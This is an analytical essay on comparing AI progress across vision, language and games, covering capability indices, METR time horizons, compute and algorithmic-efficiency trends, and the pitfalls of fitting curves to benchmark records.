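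The ability of the leading systems rose in nearly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (plausibly 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues put no dates or training compute into the calculation, so in that respect the straight line is a real result. The rate also doesn't depend much on any particular benchmark. When they repeatedly dropped benchmarks at random, it stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of cases.

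However, the line covers only a short period, because the main analysis starts in 2023. Adding about 100 earlier scores extends it back to 2019 and lowers the rate to 0.42 units a year, but only a handful of systems represent the first four years. The oldest of the 38 benchmarks, LAMBADA, dates from 2016 and tests whether systems can predict the last word of a passage. The benchmarks don't include ImageNet or the Atari suite.

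One number per system is also a simplification. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses pictures. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The overall ability score therefore depends on how many tests of each kind it includes. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the questions.

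### Why this can't join the three fields before 2022

In the worked example, system A linked the two tests. Between 2013 and 2021, hardly any systems linked tests from different fields. Researchers tested image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR, language systems on SQuAD and GLUE, and Atari agents on Atari games, so AlexNet, for example, has no score on a reading test.

Ho and colleagues note that their formula never fixes the zero or the unit of ability. Take any positive number k and any number c, and replace the values as follows:

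- new ability = k × ability + c
- new difficulty = k × difficulty + c
- new slope = slope / k

Adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the two. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by a positive constant also leaves them unchanged, as long as we divide every slope by that constant. For a single connected set of tests, this is harmless, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. But if no system took tests in both of two groups, we can rescale either group alone, so the scores don't determine how abilities in one group compare with those in the other.

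Here is an invented vision test with two systems, before and after such a change, with k = 3 and c = 5:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of the 2014 system | 0 | 5 |
| Ability of the 2018 system | 2 | 11 |
| Difficulty of the test | 1 | 8 |
| Slope of the test | 1 | 1/3 |
| Expected scores | 27% and 73% | 27% and 73% |
| Gain in ability per year | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Suppose language systems gained 1 unit a year on their own tests. Vision then improved half as fast as language according to the left column, and one and a half times as fast according to the right. The data fit both columns equally well, so the relative rate is a convention. More scores from the same separate groups won't determine it.

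This problem is easy to miss because the software would still return an answer. Ho and colleagues' procedure starts every slope at 1 and penalises large values, so it would produce some unit for each field. Epoch AI's current version treats all slopes as draws from one common distribution, which in effect assumes that tests in different fields are about equally steep. In either case, the settings would determine the relative rate, not the scores.

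Gato, the 2022 network that played Atari and captioned images, could tie one point on the games scale to one point on the vision scale. That would fix c but leave k free. Fixing both takes at least two systems of different ability, each tested in both fields. Another obstacle is that Epoch AI uses only benchmarks scored from 0 to 1, which rules out raw Atari scores, perplexity and FID.

From 2023 the links do exist, because general-purpose models took the text tests in Ho and colleagues' set of benchmarks as well as those involving videos, pictures or games such as Factorio. One could give ImageNet and SQuAD to weak and strong models of this kind, then place the old specialist systems on the resulting scale. But the result would depend on how those models happened to improve. If the stronger model was far better with pictures and only slightly better with text, the formula would treat a large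 gain on vision tests as equal to a small gain on language tests. A company's decision to train on more photographs in 2025 would then shrink the estimate of every past gain in vision, including AlexNet's.

Epoch AI scales its separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity to the general index, so similar values in two of these subjects don't show that systems are equally good at both.

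### Minutes as a common unit

Researchers can also measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, which gives a unit that doesn't depend on AI systems' scores. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses these times to calculate a system's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Tasks in chess and coding can both be measured in hours of human work, even though their scoring rules differ.

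The calculation uses the same S-shaped curve. If h is the horizon and t is the time a person needs for the task,

chance of success = logistic(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

With β at 0.6, a typical value for METR's software tasks, the odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 each time the task doubles in length. A system with a horizon of 60 minutes would complete about 65% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the system runs.

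On METR's original tasks, mostly in software, the horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The early part of that trend depends on very few systems. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, it didn't test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 again, so the longer trend in METR (2026) combines the old results for those models with new results for later ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which added its latest system in May 2026, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because the set has too few tasks that long.

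In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the idea to nine existing benchmarks. Each needed public scores and an estimate of how long people take to do the tasks. Where scores were available for separate tasks or levels of difficulty, the researchers estimated both the horizon h and β. Where a benchmark gave only an overall percentage, they assumed β was 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that percentage.

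| Kind of task | 50% time horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | 50 to over 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | – | 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | – |

This is the only evidence so far that puts different kinds of task on one scale and gives comparable rates of improvement. It suggests that fields can be at very different levels and still improve at similar rates, and that some improve much more slowly.

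The human times were often rough. For contest mathematics, one of the researchers timed himself on 28 problems. For programming problems, he relied on his memory of preparing for job interviews, and estimated about 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. The driving figure comes from Tesla owners' reports of how far their cars went before a person took over. METR converted miles into minutes by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. It also noted that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, so the slow growth may be more representative of Tesla than of self-driving in general.

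The shortcut's accuracy also depends on the assumed β. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, it made growth look too fast because β there is well above 0.6.

METR tried using a video's running time as the measure of task length, but this didn't work. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline to 50% would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR then ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. The length of the needed part made little or no difference to the model's accuracy. Running time is also a poor estimate of human working time, because a longer video doesn't necessarily require more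 steps of reasoning and a person can skip through it.

### Could horizons cover ImageNet, Atari and chess?

METR would like human times for benchmarks including ImageNet and MNIST, because they could extend the trend further into the past. That would be useful for 2013 to 2022, but I expect trouble with both benchmarks.

ImageNet's photographs don't vary enough in how long they take to recognise, because people recognise most objects almost at once. The first ImageNet annotator took about a minute per photograph, but probably spent much of that finding the right name among 1,000 categories. Human time may also be a poor guide to what is hard for machines, since people and models tend to fail on different photographs. Recognition times vary even less for MNIST, since people can read nearly every digit in a moment.

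In Atari, the length of a game depends on how well someone plays, so the hours of practice a person needs to reach the agent's score might be a better measure than game length. The usual human data for Atari include only one point per game, the testers' average score after about two hours of practice. Measuring Rainbow or MuZero this way would require learning curves for people who practised for weeks or years. Even those curves wouldn't separate the best agents in Pong, where a perfect score is only slightly above the testers' average.

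Chess has much better human data, but measuring horizons on it gives strange results. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, reports an example from the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, in which the chess systems of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days and modern engines would have horizons of decades. Ho cautions that the example relies on a speculative link between Elo ratings and thinking time.

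An example with invented numbers shows how much that link matters. Suppose an engine is 1,000 Elo points stronger than a person who thinks for three minutes a move. If each doubling of thinking time adds 100 points, the person needs ten doublings to catch up, or about 51 hours a move. At 50 points per doubling, the person needs twenty, or about six years a move, and nobody has data on how well people play with that much time.

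Even so, the example shows that a horizon belongs to a particular kind of task, and that one field can be decades ahead of another on this scale without being any closer to general ability. Chess, photographs and software could in principle be plotted on one graph in minutes, but the chess line would mostly reflect an extrapolation of human performance.

### Are equal steps really equal?

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that neither scale supports the comparisons it encourages between the sizes of gains, because both are little better than ordinal as measures of ability.

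Lewis's objection applies to the S-shaped curve in the Epoch index. With a slope of 1, the curve's logistic formula makes a rise in score from 50% to 73% equal to a rise from 88% to 95%, counting each as one unit of ability. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which makes the first gain about three times the second. The two versions explained 86% and 87% of the variation in scores, so we can't tell from the scores which steps in ability are equal.

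The formula also requires every benchmark to have the same curve, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, Lewis points out, the data determine only the order of the systems' abilities. Stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others would fit the data equally well. Replacing each system's index value with its rank gives nearly the same picture, with a correlation of about 0.97. Ranks rise faster when companies release more models, whatever the size of the improvements, so a straight line in the index is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks.

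Epoch AI, by contrast, describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It acknowledges that a single value means nothing on its own and that other things people care about may not change linearly with the index.

People's impressions of the models don't clearly support that claim. In the version of the analysis that goes back to 2019, GPT-3 scores 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is more than one and a half times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, yet Ho and colleagues acknowledge that many people found the step to GPT-4 more impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that the sparse early data misled them. Lewis explains the mismatch by arguing that the sizes of the gaps were never real measurements.

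Time horizons have a true zero and a natural unit, but they measure human working time, not ability. According to Lewis, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured ability in equal steps, that one update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds it more plausible that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder. Steady gains in ability would then appear as exponential growth in minutes, and the straight line of the Epoch index and METR's exponential curve would show the same progress on different scales.

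Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. At the index's launch, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The same systems can therefore show linear progress on the index and exponential progress in horizon length, so calling AI progress linear or exponential means little without stating the unit.

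Readers of Lewis's essay mostly accepted the argument. One replied that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees with it. Another objected that temperature isn't simple either, because different thermometers agree exactly only at the points where they are calibrated to agree, yet people still built a useful science with them. That reader recommended predicting specific outcomes instead of asking how capable AI is in general. This seems fair, since the Epoch index can predict a missing benchmark score without having equal steps. But a claim that one field improved twice as fast as another needs more than good predictions within each field.

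Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty for AI systems. They used METR's results for 26 systems on 228 tasks to estimate the difficulty of each task without assuming this pattern. The pattern roughly held for most task lengths, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. On tasks held out from the fit, their method predicted success better than a version of METR's on all twelve measures they used.

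They also plotted the systems' estimated abilities without using minutes, and rescaled them to fit METR's graph. The two sets of points were almost identical. METR's overall trend therefore holds as a trend in ability on these tasks, even where the labels in minutes are misleading.

This matters for comparing fields, because the link between time and difficulty can differ from one to another. In the formula for horizons, each doubling of h multiplies the odds of success on any given task by e^β. Take two invented fields:

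| | β | Doublings per year | Odds of success multiply each year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field X | 0.3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Field Y | 0.6 | 2 | 3.3 |

X improves faster when progress is measured in minutes, but Y improves faster when it is measured in odds. METR's estimates of β differed between benchmarks, so its doubling times are more reliable as statements about task length than as a ranking of how fast systems improved. Nguyen and Fithian recommend that anyone using horizons in a new field first check that human time predicts difficulty there and that the relation is equally steep along the whole scale. They add that human time may not be the best measure for robotics.

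### What rank order alone can support

Suppose one accepts Lewis's argument in full and trusts only the order of scores. The dates on which systems passed a human score are then safe, but claims about shape, rate and the size of jumps are not:

| Claim | Does it hold with rank order alone? |
|---|---|
| A system beat ImageNet's usual human score in 2015, and one beat SQuAD 1.1's in 2018 | Yes |
| Agent57 was the first agent to beat the testers at all 57 Atari games | Yes |
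| ImageNet's largest jump came in 2012 | No, it moves to 2015 on a log-error axis |
| The ability of leading systems has risen in a straight line since 2023 | No |
| Vision improved faster than language | No, and equal steps within each field wouldn't be enough either |

Fields that share a scale are the one exception. Suppose computer use follows exactly the same path as coding, two years later. Then it passes every level two years after coding does, however we stretch or squeeze the scale, as long as we do the same for both fields. A constant delay is therefore a pattern that fields can share even if the steps on the scale aren't equal. METR's figures are at least consistent with such a delay. METR put computer use about two years behind, and with a doubling every four months, two years is six doublings, or a factor of 64, which lies within the measured gap of 40 to 100.

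A proper test would compare the dates on which each field first reached a horizon of one minute, two minutes, four minutes and so on, to see whether the delay between the fields stays the same. It would still rely on the assumption that a minute of human work marks the same level in both fields. No one has the data on how long people take that this test would need for Atari, ImageNet and the language tests of 2013 to 2022.

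## Comparing compute and efficiency instead of scores

Researchers can avoid the problem of scales by comparing what goes into AI systems instead of what they score. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. An operation is the same unit in every field, and the count has a true zero, so ratios between systems are meaningful even if one plays Go and the other writes text. Counts of training examples also have a true zero, but a photograph, a word and a frame of a video game are different units, so only the growth rates of these counts can be compared across fields.

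### How fast training compute grew

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 well-known systems. For 2009 to 2022 they fitted a separate trend to each field:

| Field | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 months | 5.1 to 7.4 | 4.0-fold |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 months | 4.1 to 6.2 | 5.7-fold |
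| Games | 13 | 4.5 months | −4.1 to 35.5 | 6.3-fold |

The intervals for vision and language overlap, so the two fields may have grown at the same rate. If the central figures are right, however, ten years of growth multiplies compute by about 1 million in the field where it doubles every 6.0 months and by about 34 million in the field where it doubles every 4.8 months.

The 4.5-month doubling time for games doesn't establish a trend or show that games grew fastest. Its interval is hard to read because a doubling time becomes infinite when growth stops and negative when compute falls. The interval for yearly growth is clearer, and runs from no growth to about 13-fold. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that they found no clear trend because they had too few systems, because different games are separate fields, or because nobody pushed games forward as systematically as vision and language.

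These rates describe famous systems. Sevilla and colleagues included a system only if it learned from data, came with experimental results, improved on the state of the art and had at least one sign of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations or use in a notable setting. They relied on their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to collect citations. They also removed a handful of systems that used far less compute than others of their time. Many of these played poker, Hanabi (a card game) or hide-and-seek, so the filter mostly affected the field with the fewest systems. The compute estimates cover only the final training run. Most should be right to within a factor of two, which is small compared with millionfold growth.

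Estimates of how fast training compute grew also depend on the dates chosen. An earlier OpenAI analysis of 15 systems found that it doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, while another analysis found that doubling took more than two years from 2018 to 2020. Sevilla and colleagues estimate an overall doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. They think a separate group of systems using much more compute emerged in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, and that mixing this group with the rest made growth before 2018 look too fast, but they aren't confident in the division.

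Compute can also be used to compare when each field reached a given scale of training, which scores can't show. By one cited estimate, GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which came out more than two and a half years earlier, so games reached roughly that scale well before language did.

### Holding performance constant

Compute can also measure efficiency, much as frames did in Dorner's study of Atari. Researchers fix a score and track how often the compute needed to reach it halves.

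In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) fixed top-5 accuracy on ImageNet at 79.1%, the level their own copy of AlexNet reached. They then retrained later networks from public code and counted the operations each needed to reach that accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 1/22 as many passes through the training images as AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it used 1/44 of the compute. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed to reach this accuracy halved every 16 months.

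The factor of 44 depends on small details. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy, 0.3 points below its final result, after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. A smoother schedule for adjusting the newer networks' weights also raised their measured efficiency, often by a factor of two to four.

The target matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated halving times for several levels of top-1 accuracy:

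| Target accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

When the target score is close to the record, an old network might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach it, so any network that does reach it looks enormously more efficient. The same thing happened in Atari, where the hardest game produced the largest efficiency gain.

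To avoid choosing a target, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one formula to the published results of more than a hundred ImageNet networks. In it, accuracy depends on the amount of training data and on "effective compute":

effective compute (in logarithms) = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × ln(compute)

Each year of better methods adds b, and each doubling of actual compute adds c × ln 2. Better methods are therefore worth one doubling of compute every (c × ln 2) / b years. With the estimates of 0.159 for b and 0.154 for c, that is 0.67 years, or about 8 months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave an average of 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

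Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, adapted this approach to perplexity on the Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia articles. They used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. In their formula, better methods reduce both the number of weights and the amount of text that a model needs. Compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so the rates add:

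1 / T(compute) = 1 / T(weights) + 1 / T(text)

where each T is a halving time. If the weights needed halved every 24 months and the text every 12, for example, the compute needed would halve every 8. Ho and colleagues' actual estimate was 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Pooling the ten best of about 90 versions of the formula gave a similar central figure but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

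| Task | Resource | Halving time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (Hernandez and Brown) | Operations | 16 months | – |
| ImageNet (Erdil and Besiroglu) | Operations | 9 months | 4 to 25 (95% interval) |
| Word prediction (Ho and colleagues) | Operations | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 (95% interval) |
| Atari (Dorner) | Frames played | 11 months | 10 to 18 (for other target scores) |

The central estimates are close, but the intervals are too wide to show that the rates are equal. The results are also consistent with compute requirements halving every 20 months in vision and every 5 months in language. The Atari figure, moreover, measures frames rather than compute. An agent that replays old frames many times may need fewer new frames but more operations for each one, so its sample efficiency can rise while its compute efficiency falls.

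Hernandez and Brown give figures in operations for two games. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero at Go with an eighth of the compute about a year later, and a rerun of OpenAI Five needed a fifth of the original's compute two months later. But in each case a single group was improving its own recent system, and Hernandez and Brown caution against comparing these rates with those of a whole field over several years.

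Fields with similar halving times can also differ in where their gains came from. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 25% to 70% of the improvement on ImageNet to better methods, depending on which two networks they compare. For language, Ho and colleagues attribute 5% to 40% to better methods and the rest to larger models and more data. Both estimates use Shapley values, which average each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be changed. If these shares are roughly right, progress in language depended more on growth in scale than progress in vision did.

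### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

All these halving times depend on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large systems. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The earlier estimate implied that models had become about 22,000 times more efficient over roughly a decade, although Ho and colleagues had warned that their data showed no gain even half that large.

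Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks and removed recent improvements one at a time. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the recurrent network common before the Transformer, but the improvements combined gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Even with published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain was under 100-fold.

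They then compared LSTMs with Transformers at several sizes, and the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's prediction error falls as C^(−p) for the old design and C^(−q) for the new one, where C is compute and q is larger than p. The factor by which the new design saves compute is then proportional to

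C^(1 − p/q)

As an invented example, suppose p is 0.06 and q is 0.08. The saving then grows as C^0.25, so using 10,000 times as much compute makes the saving ten times larger, even without new ideas.

Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers. Dividing compute better between model size and training text added another factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, which means the compute needed halved every 11 months instead of every 8. For very small models, the total gain was only about 20-fold, or one halving every two and a half years.

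The rate also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two, a growth rate of zero.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) had reported that better designs reduce errors without changing how steeply errors fall, though it varied the amount of data instead of compute. Ho and colleagues derived a separate estimate from the many benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which is somewhat higher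 than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The exact factor is uncertain, but the evidence that the Transformer's advantage depends on scale seems good.

This weakens the comparison between fields. If efficiency gains grow with the amount of compute used, a field that uses more compute will appear to improve its methods faster, even if both fields adopt the same ideas. Similar efficiency trends in vision and language may therefore partly reflect the similar growth in their compute, so I wouldn't count the two similarities as independent evidence of a common pattern.

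A fixed target can also miss the most important progress. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, notes that methods may improve faster at reducing the compute needed for existing abilities than at producing new ones. Hernandez and Brown suspect the opposite. They guess that scaling up the original Atari agent to play Go at AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo did, an efficiency gain that a record starting with AlphaGo leaves out.

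### How much compute it takes to halve errors

The link between inputs and results is the subject of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, by Neil Thompson and colleagues. They collected published error rates and compute for two vision tasks and three language tasks, and fitted the formula

compute = constant × (1 / error rate)^k

Halving the error rate then takes 2^k times as much compute. They published estimates in 2020 and revised them in 2022. The table gives their results using the capacity of the hardware and the length of training, the measure available for the most tasks:

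| Task | k in 2020 | k in 2022 (95% interval) | Compute to halve errors (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming photographs (ImageNet) | 14 | 10.8 (9.5 to 12.3) | 1,800 times as much |
| Finding objects in pictures (MS COCO) | About 50 | 16.0 (13.0 to 21.3) | 66,000 times |
| Answering questions (SQuAD 1.1) | 7.7 | 10.5 (8.3 to 14.3) | 1,400 times |
| Finding names in text (CoNLL 2003) | About 50 | 37.2 (20.4 to 200) | 160 billion times |
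| Translating English to French (WMT 2014) | About 50 | No reliable estimate | – |

The exponents differ more between tasks than between fields. ImageNet and SQuAD have nearly the same exponent, although one tests vision and the other language. The exponents for the two vision tasks differ more, as do those for the two language tasks with estimates for 2022.

Several of these figures are uncertain. The estimated exponent for finding objects fell from about 50 to 16 in two years, and the 2022 estimates for the two language tasks rest on only 12 systems each. The results also depend on how error is defined. For translation, Thompson and colleagues appear to have counted everything short of a perfect BLEU score as error. Since good translations can score badly on BLEU, much of that "error" can't be removed, which makes the exponent too high. Mistakes in the answer keys of other tests have a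 similar effect.

For ImageNet, they also allowed for methods improving over time. Three years of better methods were then worth a tenfold increase in compute, or one doubling every 11 months, which falls between the two estimates for vision above. This analysis used a different measure of compute, the number of operations in the network. Allowing for better methods raised k from about 12 to 15.5, because part of the apparent benefit of more compute had come from better methods introduced in the same years.

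### Shared inputs and unequal results

Thompson and colleagues' formula shows why equal growth in compute doesn't imply equal growth in ability. If compute doubles every T months, the error rate halves every k × T months. With a doubling every 6 months for every task, the 2022 exponents give:

- about 5 years to halve errors on ImageNet and SQuAD;
- 8 years for finding objects in pictures;
- more than 18 years for finding names in text.

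This is roughly what happened on ImageNet, where top-1 error fell from about 37% for AlexNet, by Erdil and Besiroglu's figure, to 9.0% for CoCa in under ten years, or roughly one halving every five years. But the same growth in compute would have produced hardly any visible progress on finding names in text. Even if the exponents were equal, that would show only that errors fell at the same rate, not that ability grew equally.

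The inputs to AI progress provide some evidence of a shared cause. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes long-run progress in AI to compute, data and more efficient algorithms, with examples from Go, speech recognition and language. Controlled experiments strengthen this explanation, since trends that rise together could be a coincidence. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* reports that errors in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition fell as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent that differed between tasks. We would expect this if a shared cause affected each field to a different degree. It is better evidence that the fields' improvement curves have a common shape than that the fields improve at a common rate.

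The three fields also shared many methods. Hernandez and Brown credit much of the gain on ImageNet to techniques that aren't specific to images, such as connections that let information skip layers. All three fields could use graphics processors, which had made neural networks up to 35 times faster to train by 2012.

A shared cause can produce jumps at different times in different fields, because companies decided where to use the hardware. The surge in compute for games began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, while Ho and colleagues place the sharp increase for language models around 2018 and 2019. By rough estimates, DeepMind spent $35 million training AlphaGo Zero to play Go in 2017, before anyone had spent that much on a language model, and training GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020.

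## Fitting curves and testing for a common pattern

The last step in building a comparative graph is to fit a curve to each field's record. The curve gives a rate of progress, and comparing several curves gives some evidence about the shape of that progress. But most records from 2013 to 2022 have fewer than ten points, and adding or removing one point can change the result.

### Three curves

If t is time in years and y is the score, the usual candidates are

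straight line: y = a + b × t

exponential: y = a × e^(b × t)

S-curve: y = L / (1 + e^(−k × (t − m)))

On a straight line, the score gains b points every year. On an exponential curve, it grows by the same factor every year and doubles every ln 2 / b years. An S-curve starts almost exactly like an exponential. It is steepest at time m, when it is halfway to its ceiling L, and then levels off.

The standard fitting method, least squares, picks the values of a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Taking logarithms turns the exponential into a straight line, ln y = ln a + b × t, so the same method fits both. But the two fits weigh errors differently. A 100-point error counts the same at a score of 200 as at 2,000 when fitting the raw scores, but far more at 200 when fitting the logarithms.

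### Why a few points rarely separate them

Here is an invented system whose odds of success double every year and reach 1 to 1 in year 10, beside the exponential curve that it resembles at the start:

| Year | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| 8 | 20% | 25% |
| 10 | 50% | 100% |

The curves differ by at most 0.4 percentage points up to year 6. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 6% typically varies by about 0.75 points by chance, so nobody could tell in year 6 which curve the system was following. Four years later, one curve predicts a score of 50% and the other 100%.

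Choosing the curve with the smallest errors doesn't solve this, because a curve with more parameters can always fit the existing points at least as well. A reader of *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raised this objection to a line with a bend, since the extra parameter can remove the error on the last point.

One remedy is to penalise the extra numbers. The Akaike information criterion does this with

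AIC = 2k − 2 ln(likelihood)

where k counts the adjustable numbers and the likelihood is how probable the data would be if the curve were right. Lower is better. A related criterion, BIC, replaces 2k with k × ln n, where n is the number of points, and so is stricter once there are eight or more. Another remedy is to fit the curve to the early results and see how well it predicts the later ones.

### How the choice of points changes a slope

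Changing only the start date of a series can more than double the estimated rate of progress. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the horizon of the best systems doubles every 196 days if the series starts in 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023 and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. Errors in the data have much less effect on the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. Some variations changed the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3, but none changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

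A fit that starts late in the data may still be right. METR's first report suggested that progress had sped up in 2024, but its six data points were too few to establish this. *METR Time Horizons* reports that later models followed the faster trend.

Fitting a curve only to record-setting results can bias its slope in either direction. Chance alone raises the record as results accumulate. If chance moves each score by about 2 points and the total number of published results doubles every year, from two to sixteen, the record rises by an average of 2.4 points in three years without any progress.

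A list of record-setters stops at the last record, so it leaves out any stagnation afterwards. For Atari, a least-squares fit from DQN to MuZero shows the median score doubling every 11 months. Adding one point for June 2021, when MuZero still held the record, lengthens the doubling time to 14 months.

*How to game the METR plot* goes further, arguing that exponential growth follows almost by definition from the S-shaped formula behind the horizons and METR's practice of mostly adding systems it expects to set a new record. That seems too strong, because the formula doesn't determine how many months pass between releases. But leaving out weaker systems does make the trend look tidier.

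### Three records, fitted

The Atari median, the top-5 error on ImageNet and perplexity on the Penn Treebank provide one series from each field. The fits below use only results that set a record. They exclude ImageNet results that used extra training data, and Penn Treebank results that used outside text or dynamic evaluation. This leaves five points for Atari, five for ImageNet and seven for the Penn Treebank. Results dated only by year are placed in the middle of that year.

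R² is the share of the variation in a series that the fitted line accounts for:

| Series | Raw scores: change per year | R² | Logarithms: change per year | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari median | +427 points | 0.61 | +108% | 0.84 |
| ImageNet top-5 error | −2.9 points | 0.88 | −35% | 0.99 |
| Penn Treebank perplexity | −6.4 points | 0.97 | −9% | 0.97 |

The Atari record, plotted as raw scores, is low until early 2018, rises steeply within six months and then goes almost flat. A logarithmic axis spreads the gains more evenly but still leaves a steep stretch in the middle. The median more than quadrupled between March and September 2018, then rose by only 6% over the next 14 months.

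ImageNet error rates fell by 4.7 percentage points, then by 5.0, 3.1 and 1.3, which looks like a slowdown on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, the same data form an almost straight line, as Constantin found with data up to 2016.

The Penn Treebank record looks similar on linear and logarithmic axes. Perplexity fell by less than half, and over such a short range an exponential curve is hard to tell from a straight line.

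The next table gives the doubling or halving time from the logarithmic fits, with and without the points at the ends:

| Series | All points | Without the first | Without the last | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari median doubles every | 11 months | 8 months | 11 months | 3.6 months |
| ImageNet error halves every | 19 months | 20 months | 17 months | 17 months |
| Penn Treebank perplexity halves every | 90 months | 85 months | 86 months | 75 months |

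Removing both end points hardly changes the ImageNet rate but triples the Atari rate, because the three remaining Atari points cover only 11 months of 2017 and 2018. The Penn Treebank rate depends more on which systems are included than on the end points. Adding GPT-3, which was trained on text from outside the benchmark, cuts the halving time from 90 months to 58.

### Predicting the last point

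A fairer comparison of the two curves is to hide the last record in each series, fit both to the rest and see which comes closer:

| Hidden result | Straight line | Exponential | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari median, November 2019 | 1,490% | 2,061% | 2,041% |
| ImageNet top-5 error, 2017 | −3.6% | 1.6% | 2.25% |
| Penn Treebank perplexity, September 2019 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 50.1 |

The exponential is closer in all three cases. For ImageNet, the straight line gives an error rate below zero, which is impossible. That is a good reason to reject a straight line for any long extrapolation, however well it fits the early years.

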